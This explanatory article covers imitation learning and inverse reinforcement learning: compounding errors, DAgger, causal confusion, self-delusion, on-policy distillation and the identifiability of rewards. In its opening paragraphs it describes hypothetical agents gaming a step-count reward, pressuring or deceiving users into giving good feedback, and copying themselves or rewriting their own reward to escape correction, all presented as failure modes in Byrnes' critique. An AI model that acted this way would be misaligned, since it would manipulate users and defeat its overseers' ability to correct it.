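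Byrnes agrees that future AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but thinks this proposal would fail. An agent whose reward depends on a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't fix this, because the agent can then score higher by pressuring or deceiving the user into giving good feedback. Letting the network combine 100 signals in different ways doesn't help either if every combination rewards something dangerous.

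Silver and Sutton's proposal looks similar to an assistance game, but it uses feedback differently. In an assistance game, the person's reaction is evidence about a reward that the robot can't change, so a forced smile gives the robot no information and has no value. Feedback in Silver and Sutton's system helps to determine the reward itself, so a forced smile can earn as much reward as a real one.

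Byrnes also objects that engineers won't always be able to fix a bad reward as they do now, by training an agent, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. This works for the courier robot, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for a while, but it stops working once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. If the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, feedback arrives too late. Engineers could give the agent less reason to make such plans by rewarding only short-term results, but they would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

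No experiment has shown whether user feedback would correct a very capable agent in time, and Silver and Sutton don't describe their reward network in enough detail for anyone to check it. Byrnes is more confident that today's language models will be kind, because they get most of their habits from people. An agent that learned almost entirely from rewards would not get its habits this way. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since something in the human brain makes kindness rewarding, but nobody knows how to write it.

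## Does a record of someone else's actions teach a learner to act?

An agent that learns by trial and error practises in the situations its own actions lead to, whereas one that learns from a record sees only the situations its demonstrator reached. For example, a delivery robot might learn from the record of a competent courier who never stepped off the kerb by mistake. If the robot does, nothing in the record shows how to get back. The robot is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen. Researchers call these compounding errors, and they explain how a robot can predict the courier's actions very accurately and still fail at the job.

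### Why small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the copy picks a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert reaches. Until its first mistake, the copy is in one of those situations, so the probability that it makes any mistake during a run is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake it could end up anywhere. In the worst case every remaining step costs the full 1, which adds up to at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

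$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T \times T\epsilon = J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\hat\pi$ is the copy and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

If a task has 100 steps and a copy errs once in 1,000 decisions in the situations the demonstrator reached, then $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$. The copy has up to a 10% chance of making a mistake during a run, and a mistake can add up to 100 to the cost, so the bound on the extra cost is 10. If the copy were equally accurate in the situations it reaches itself, it would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If each mistake added 1 to the cost, the extra cost would be 0.1.

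The larger figure is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. In an example by Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous prediction. A program with an error rate of 0.001 in training can then average about 4.7 mistakes over 100 items.

How much a mistake costs depends on whether the expert could recover from it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use $u$ for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest. Letting the learner act for one more step changes the expected cost by nothing if it picks the expert's action, and by at most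 $u$ if it doesn't. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. A robot that steps off a kerb can step back on, so $u$ is small. If the path runs along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

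To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, engineers need to know what the expert would do in them. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that collects this information:

1. The expert does the task, and the engineers record each situation and the expert's action.
2. They train a policy to predict the actions from the situations.
3. The policy does the task, and they record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
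4. The expert says what they would have done in each of these situations.
5. The engineers add the new situations and answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 3.

After enough rounds, they keep the policy that does best in tests. In early rounds, the expert can also take control some of the time, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

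Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A human expert supplied the steering. When a policy was trained only on the expert's laps, the kart kept falling off. Adding more laps didn't help, because they were all very similar and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, which used about one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

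In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy trained only on the expert's recorded play often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. Policies trained with DAgger got stuck too at first, but they were then trained on what the expert would do in those positions, and they learned to get out.

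DAgger's guarantee is a little weaker than the comparison between 10 and 0.1 suggests. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations from all the rounds. It may well be higher than 0.001, because this policy has to handle recoveries as well as ordinary driving.

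DAgger and the imitator that asks for help also need an expert who keeps answering questions. Engineers have to let a half-trained policy act, which is harmless in a video game but can be dangerous on a public road.

### When plain cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. They studied the usual form of cloning, which maximises the log probability of the recorded actions. Let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $R$ the largest possible total reward. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the reward that the copy loses compared with the expert is at most

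$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula. With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, about 1,400 recorded runs are enough to keep the loss below 0.1, whether a run takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, $R$ equals $T$, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square.

The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. A run by the copy and a run by the expert are the same until the first disagreement, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. The engineers can therefore estimate it from the expert's runs alone. The older argument bounded this probability by adding up the error rates of all the steps, which overcounts because a run with ten errors is counted ten times, even though the policy left the expert's path only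 once.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The expert's policy is among the candidates. If none of the candidates matches the expert, the loss can again grow with the length of the task.
- The learner uses the same adjustable numbers at every step, as a neural network normally does. If it has to learn a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates grows with $T$, and the penalty returns.
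- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random and can earn a reward at every step, the number of runs needed may grow with $T^2$. Asking the expert questions during training doesn't remove this worst case.

The first condition probably wasn't met in the racing game, which would explain why more laps didn't help. The learner there computed its steering angle as a weighted sum of the colours in a tiny image, and a person almost certainly doesn't steer that way. Foster and colleagues met the condition by giving the copy the same type of network as the expert. The copy's shortfall then didn't grow with task length in a simulation of walking or in an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close a string of brackets correctly, apparently because longer strings need a more complicated policy.

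Even when all the conditions hold, asking the expert questions can help a learner with some problems. For example, the expert's first action might be very hard to predict, while the action that corrects a wrong first move is easy. A learner that can ask questions can learn this correction, which the record never shows, so it doesn't need to copy the first action well.

### Why continuous actions are harder

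A learner copying an expert can press the same button or write the same word, but it can't turn a steering wheel by exactly the same angle. When steering, it therefore disagrees with the expert slightly at almost every step, so an argument based on the first disagreement no longer helps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic copy of an expert can make far larger errors when it acts than it makes on the expert's data. The ratio between the two errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in control problems that look easy, where the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the effects of any disturbance die away quickly. As an illustration of exponential growth, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches nearly 14 metres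 after 100 steps.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert's way of acting keeps its own world steady but would destabilise the other, and the record doesn't contain enough data for the learner to tell which world it is in. Doing nothing would keep both worlds steady, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. If the learner imitates the expert well on the recorded data, it destabilises one of the two worlds, and its errors grow there.

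In a simulation of such a problem, acting randomly and taking no action both gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but eventually did better than all of them.

The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's recorded runs, including IRL and offline RL without further interaction. But it applies only to certain kinds of policy, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe three ways around it. The robot can commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), which helped in their simulation. It can draw its actions from a more flexible probability distribution, as diffusion policies do. Engineers can also collect expert data from a wide enough range of situations, and then even simple cloning works if the expert's actions keep the system stable. If the system can be unstable by itself and the data doesn't cover such a range, no method that learns only from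 the record avoids the exponential penalty in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues' walking simulation also had continuous actions but showed no such penalty, so not every task with continuous actions is hard. Engineers who have only a record may not be able to tell in advance whether their task is hard. Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them.

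### Copying a by-product of the action

Besides lacking data on the right situations, a learner can fail by attributing the expert's actions to the wrong feature of a situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from video that shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. If the dashboard is hidden, the same network learns to brake in response to what is on the road.

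Recording more driving by the same expert doesn't correct this mistake, because the light comes on with the brake in every new recording too. Engineers normally test a copy on recordings they kept out of training, but this doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the light also predicts braking in those.

In real driving data, the by-product is often the driver's previous action. Suppose a driver changes action in only 2% of video frames. A copy that always repeats the last action matches the driver in the other 98%, but once it stops at a red light, it never starts again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

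De Haan and colleagues reproduce a comparison from earlier work that shows the same pattern in a realistic driving game. One network received its car's recent positions as input, and the other didn't. The network with this history predicted held-out driving better (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove only 54% as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

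De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. Imitators trained with this input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those trained without it, or never caught up. Extra data can therefore help if a by-product such as the previous action is an imperfect guide to the next one, but it may take a great deal.

To fix this, they trained one network to act under any assumption about which inputs matter. They then tested the assumptions by asking the expert what to do in situations where different assumptions led to different actions, or by letting the network act and recording its total reward. On two control tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to find the inputs the expert actually used. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to the expert to reach similar rewards on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the Atari games,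 however, only the runs with rewards worked.

Engineers can also add information about the demonstrator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of demonstrators' gaze to steer the network's attention towards what they looked at as they acted. But no general solution still works from the record alone. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews cases from driving and robotics and finds that each needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The general remedy it lists is to question the expert as in DAgger, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

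### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A copy can go wrong even if it predicts the expert perfectly and attends to all the right inputs, because the expert may have known something that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion and illustrates it with an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and which contains a frog. The courier example shows the same error.

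Suppose the customer is equally likely to be at the left or the right door of a house. The office phones the human courier to say which, but the record doesn't include the calls. The courier knocks at the correct door 90% of the time and at the wrong one by mistake the other 10%. The customer answers 70% of knocks at the correct door, and nobody answers at the wrong one.

A robot has learned from a very long record to predict exactly what the courier does next, given everything that has happened so far. The robot gets no phone calls. The courier starts at each door half the time, so the robot picks a door at random and knocks on the left one. What should it now conclude about where the customer is?

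The usual way to answer is Bayes' rule, which the imitator that asks for help uses to weigh its candidates. With $\theta$ for the correct door, $a$ for the knock and $o$ for what followed,

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the human courier had knocked on the left, the knock alone would be good evidence that the customer was there:

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{knock left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

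The robot's predictions reflect this, because they describe a courier who got the call. But the robot picked the door at random, so its knock says nothing about where the customer is. The correct calculation leaves out the factor for the action:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from the theory of causation and marks an intervention, an action chosen from outside the process that produced the data. The table compares the two calculations for the case where nobody answers.

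| Probability that the customer is at the left door | Knock counted as evidence | Knock treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before knocking | 50% | 50% |
| After knocking left, before any answer | 90% | 50% |
| After one unanswered knock on the left | 73% | 23% |
| After two unanswered knocks on the left | 88% | 8% |

After one failure, the robot knocks on the left again with a probability of 68%, when the probability should be 28%. After two, it is even more confident, though it has gained no evidence for the left door. The robot's probabilities are correct as predictions about the human courier, because a courier who twice ignores the lack of an answer probably knows that the customer is there.

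A longer record can't help, because the robot already predicts the courier perfectly. Engineers also can't fix the problem by searching the record for runs that begin with the robot's own choice. The courier's runs that begin at the left door mostly come from days when the customer was there, so they don't show what usually happens after a random knock. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a solution would need added assumptions about the missing information, and they leave open how to do this when training a network.

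Engineers also need to know what causes what before they can decide which actions to treat as interventions and what follows from them. For example, if the customer heard the van and walked to whichever door the courier chose, a knock on the left would mean that the customer was on the left, even if the robot had picked the door at random.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, in which an expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time. In three runs of 20 rounds each, an imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines and mostly chose the best one by the end of each run. Three runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but the difference between the imitators follows from the mathematics.

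Language models face the same problem because they write one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next prediction. People often know things that they don't state in what they write. If a model writes, as a guess, that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, its next prediction may treat that sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu. The effect is small when the rest of the text makes the answer clear, for instance because the user has pasted in the menu. It is larger when the text is ambiguous and the model can't get more information.

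### What on-policy data fix and what they cost

Data from the learner's own behaviour can fix all three problems if the right person supplies the answers. The expert addresses compounding errors by showing the learner how to recover from its mistakes. The data also helps with causal confusion because the learner reaches situations where the by-product and the real cause do not occur together, such as when a pedestrian is in front of the car but the brake light is off.

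An expert can correct self-delusion only if the expert knows the hidden fact. Suppose the robot knocks wherever it likes during training, and after each knock a courier who got the phone call says which door to try next. After an unanswered knock on the left, the courier would say "left" only 28% of the time, so a network that learns to predict these answers learns not to treat its own knocks as evidence. Ortega and colleagues point out that this method resembles DAgger but serves another purpose. DAgger would add little if a learner could predict the expert perfectly, but when a fact is hidden, even a perfect predictor goes wrong without the expert's answers about its own runs. Rewards can also correct the robot, since it gets no reward for knocking at the wrong door.

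The price is the expert's time, the harm that the learner may do while it practises, and the computing needed to produce new attempts throughout training. The first two are much smaller if the expert is another language model. In on-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace across many training methods, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model guides it on that answer. In a common version, the signal for each token $a_t$ is

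$$w_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the text so far. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if it gives it a lower one. The student gets a signal for every token, whereas a program that checks the final answer gives one for the whole text.

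*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach often beats training on the teacher's own answers and needs much less data. More recent comparisons have found a smaller or less consistent advantage. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) changed whose answers the student trained on while keeping everything else the same, and separately varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence between the two models. In its main experiments, students with 1 billion parameters learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from teachers with 8 billion. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own answers and 73% with the teacher's.

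The direction of the divergence mattered more. When it was measured from the teacher to the student, which penalises the student for missing tokens that the teacher favours, accuracy was between 71% and 73% whoever wrote the answers. In the other direction, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%, and the student's own answers worked better. They also helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, under both directions. One would expect an advantage there, because the student is more likely to write something the teacher would not when a problem is unlike those it trained on.

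Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, asked whether the student has to keep writing new answers as it improves. They had it write one set of answers before training and reused them throughout. The fixed set gave better results than fresh answers in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, and training was up to 11.4 times faster. In one pair, training on the fixed answers raised the accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics from 9.0% to 39.8%. Standard on-policy distillation had reached 26.2%, but that figure came from another team's experiment. When Zhao and colleagues ran both methods with the same limit on answer length, the gap at the end of training was 9.5 percentage points.

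The fixed set of the student's answers also beat answers written by the teacher in both pairs where this was tested, so it still mattered that the answers were the student's own. The paper's explanation is that when the two models differ a lot, the student's answers get longer during training and may fall into loops of self-correction. The teacher would rarely write such text, so its guidance there is less reliable. DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, which may not be true when the expert is a language model.

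Fresh answers worked about as well as fixed ones, or slightly better, when the two models already gave high probability to similar tokens. In the most similar pair, both methods raised accuracy from 67.1% to 74.1%. Fixed answers did worse when the student had received only basic pretraining, because its first attempts were too poor to learn from.

These comparisons provide little evidence about self-delusion. The teacher and the student read the same text, so the teacher has no extra information about the problem for the student to wrongly infer from its own words. But the teacher learned from people who knew more than they wrote. If the student states something false early in an answer, the teacher may judge the words that follow as though a well-informed person had written the false statement, and pass that misjudgment on to the student.

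## Can a person's goals be recovered from a record of behaviour?

A robot that has inferred a flower penalty of 4.94 can work out what to do during roadworks, while a robot that copied the courier's habits can't. This advantage depends on the penalty being right, and the robot could get it wrong for two reasons. First, many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even an endless record may not single out one of them. Second, behaviour depends on how well people choose as well as on what they want, so an observer who misjudges how the courier makes decisions will also misjudge the courier's goals.

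Neither problem matters much to an engineer who only wants to imitate somebody. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an inferred reward can help with imitation even if it doesn't match the demonstrator's real intentions. But it must match them if the aim is to find out what the person wants.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

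Suppose the courier's world has only three states: the gate, the flower bed and the door. The pavement is a single move from the gate to the door, worth 6 as before. The table gives two rewards for this world, with no discounting.

| Move | Courier who dislikes trampling flowers | Courier who dislikes arriving with muddy shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to door by the pavement | 6 | 6 |
| Gate to flower bed | −5.94 | −1 |
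| Flower bed to door | 9 | 4.06 |
| Whole route across the flowers | 3.06 | 3.06 |

The first reward applies the penalty of 4.94 when the courier steps onto the flowers, and the second applies it when the courier walks from the flower bed to the door. Each route has the same return under both rewards, so both couriers take the pavement in 95% of deliveries.

The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping, which adds an amount to each move that depends only on where the move starts and ends:

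$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and the potential $\Phi$ can take any value in each state. In the table, $\Phi$ is 4.94 for the flower bed and zero for the gate and the door. Over a run of $T$ moves, the additions cancel except at the two ends, which leaves $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. This is zero for both routes in the table, because they start at the gate and end at the door.

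A longer record doesn't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly. In their model, people pick better actions more often, with inverse temperature $\beta$. They prove that the rewards that fit the policy are exactly those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

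where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $v$ can give any number at all to each state. The record determines the first term and says nothing about $v$.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A world with three states and two actions in each has six unknown rewards. The two action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers, leaving three degrees of freedom in the rewards. The rewards can't be pinned down because a choice reflects the sum of an action's immediate reward and the rewards it leads to later, and watching the same choice again can't separate the two.

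### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If people are Boltzmann-rational and the observer has the details right, every reward that fits their behaviour differs from the true one only in these ways, so a robot can use any of them in the environment where the person was observed.

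The guarantee is weaker if the observer assumes that people always choose optimally. All the rewards that fit the behaviour then have the same best policies, but they may rank the other policies differently. This matters when a robot can't carry out any of the best policies, perhaps because its wheels can't climb a step, and has to choose among the others.

Ambiguity about the reward that was harmless can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the customer is weeding the flower bed one day and will accept the parcel there, for the usual reward of 10. Under the first reward in the table, stepping onto the flowers and handing over the parcel has a return of −5.94 + 10 = 4.06, so the robot still takes the pavement. Under the second, the return is −1 + 10 = 9, so the robot walks onto the flowers. The penalty for muddy shoes applies only on the way to the door, and the robot doesn't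 have to go there that day.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping does not change which policies are best in any environment. This holds only if the reward for every move includes its adjustment, even for moves nobody has seen. Handing over a parcel in the flower bed is a new move, and a robot that gives it the usual reward of 10 leaves out the adjustment.

Shifting reward from one outcome of an action to another can cause a similar problem. Suppose customers answer 70% of knocks. A courier who gets a reward of 10 for each answered knock behaves just like one who gets 7 for every knock, answered or not, because both average 7 per knock. On a street where customers answer only 10% of knocks, a knock is worth an average of 1 to the first courier and still 7 to the second.

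This is why economists care more about the exact reward than many robotics engineers do. Rawat and Rust explain that economists mainly want to predict the effects of changes, such as the untried car taxes in Denmark, whereas IRL researchers mainly want to train machines from demonstrations.

### Watching people in more than one environment

Observing behaviour in a second environment can distinguish between rewards that the first leaves ambiguous. When the customer is weeding, the courier who dislikes trampling would take the pavement about 87% of the time, while the one who dislikes muddy shoes would take it about 5% of the time. A few such deliveries would be enough to tell them apart.

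Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an observer knows how people with the same reward behave in two environments, or with two discount factors, the reward is usually determined up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect behaviour in the endless tasks they study. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the two policies give $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values.

However, the environments have to differ in the right way. The roadworks make the pavement longer, but every route across the flowers still ends at the door. Both couriers would therefore take the six-step pavement 72% of the time, and the observer could not tell which is which. Cao and colleagues also warn that if two environments differ in the right way but only slightly, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward.

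Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which it watches the expert. This suits a robotics laboratory, which can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The learner first tries every available environment. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment that would add the most information.

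It measures information by how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward. With an inverse temperature of 1, the information one delivery gives about the flower penalty is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the courier crosses the flowers. This is $0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$ with the four-step pavement and $0.28 \times 0.72 \approx 0.20$ with the six-step one, so a delivery during the roadworks is about four times as informative about the size of the penalty. Neither layout gives any information about the difference between trampling and muddy shoes.

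Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, however many environments there are to choose from. In an environment that was not among those choices, some error may always remain, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

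Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same pattern for learning in one environment. The squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, but they weight the error in each part of the reward by how much the behaviour reveals about it. Parts that the behaviour reveals nothing about have zero weight, so the result is no evidence that the learner gets them right.

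Economists often make rewards recoverable by assuming they already know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing. The record then determines the rewards for all the other actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the classic version of this result to Magnac and Thesmar. This approach needs no second environment, but any error in the assumed rewards carries over to the inferred ones.

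### Keeping every reward that fits

Engineers can also keep every reward that fits the recorded behaviour instead of picking one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several people who pursue the same goal imperfectly. The engineers specify how far each person's return can fall below that of the best policy, then keep only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit.

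Suppose the flower penalty $c$ is the only unknown for the courier. If $c$ is above 2, the pavement is better, and the courier's crossings lose an average of $0.05(c-2)$ per delivery. If $c$ is below 2, using the pavement loses an average of $0.95(2-c)$. With a declared limit of 0.2 on the average loss, every penalty from 1.79 to 6 fits. A second courier with the same limit who crosses the flowers in 20% of deliveries would narrow that range to between 1.79 and 3.

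Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set. The set must shrink if a new demonstrator has a low enough limit and often does things that nobody in the data has done. If the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour, the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if none of them is nearly optimal. They also construct cases in which the set's error becomes arbitrarily small, while two standard methods that each pick a single reward stay wrong by a fixed amount.

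The set still includes useless rewards. No amount of data can rule out a flower penalty of exactly 2, because it makes the routes equally good for the courier, so any choice between them is consistent with it. Engineers therefore need a further rule for choosing a reward from the set.

The limits also have to be correct. If the true penalty is 4.94, the second courier's crossings lose 0.59 per delivery, so the declared limit of 0.2 wrongly excludes the true penalty from the set. To declare a limit, the engineers must already know something about how well people choose, which they can't learn from the record alone.

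### Goals and mistakes

The courier's penalty of 4.94 came from assuming an inverse temperature $\beta$ of 1. For other values of $\beta$, the same 95% record gives

$$c = 2 + \frac{\ln 19}{\beta}$$

A negative $\beta$ describes someone who picks the worse option more often than the better one. The table shows what a reward-maximising robot would conclude in each case.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Inferred flower penalty | Robot's route, four-step pavement | Robot's route, six-step pavement | Predicted share of human deliveries by six-step pavement |
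|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94 | Pavement | Pavement | 72% |
| 2 | 3.47 | Pavement | Flower bed | 26% |
| −1 | −0.94 | Flower bed | Flower bed | 99% |

With $\beta = -1$, the penalty is negative, so the courier likes trampling flowers but usually fails to do it. Confusing $\beta = 1$ with $\beta = 2$ causes trouble only during the roadworks, but confusing it with $\beta = -1$ makes the robot trample the flowers immediately.

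We could watch the courier during the roadworks to see which prediction in the last column comes true, but this test assumes that each step has a reward of −1 and each arrival a reward of 10. Without that assumption, we can reverse the sign of every reward, so that the courier likes walking, hates completing deliveries and enjoys trampling flowers. With $\beta = -1$, this courier would behave exactly like the ordinary courier with $\beta = 1$, in this garden and every other.

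Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

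They first prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. Their one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Whatever an agent does without knowing the reward, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as it would under the worst possible combination of policy and reward.

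### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest of many explanations for the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the wrong answers when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. This is surprising, because one would expect a preference for simplicity to rule out explanations such as that a courier hates deliveries and always fails to avoid them.

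Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour are enough to compute the policy, by applying one to the other. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy:

- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
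- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the rewards in the previous pair made negative.

The true pair is probably longer than any of these, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which getting people to think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

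The fully reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

The argument has two gaps. First, program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can briefly express steps like adding a minus sign. Second, they don't prove that the true pair is complicated. They only give evidence that people disagree about what counts as a mistake and that nobody has found a simple rule for it. But the result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on the true pair being complicated, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't identify the true pair.

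They considered other measures of simplicity too. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the absurd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated doesn't remove them either, because one absurd explanation can cover some situations and another can cover the rest.

An example from their paper shows how two opposite goals can produce the same sensible-looking action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but to interpret her choices we would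 have to assume that she usually acts in her own interests.

The courier's five crossings, which could be lapses or responses to rain, present a milder version of the problem. Kang proves that any possible record has the same probability under the standard mathematical model of lapses as under that of responses to rain. Yet each crossing left the courier 2.94 worse off if it was a lapse, and no worse off if there was a good reason for it.

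### How wrong the model of choice can be

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders.

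If people are Boltzmann-rational but the observer assumes the wrong positive inverse temperature, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the data came from. This agrees with the first two rows of the courier table, where penalties of 4.94 and 3.47 both make the four-step pavement the better route.

The other results are much worse. If the observer is even slightly wrong about either the discount factor or what each action leads to, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as a very large error.

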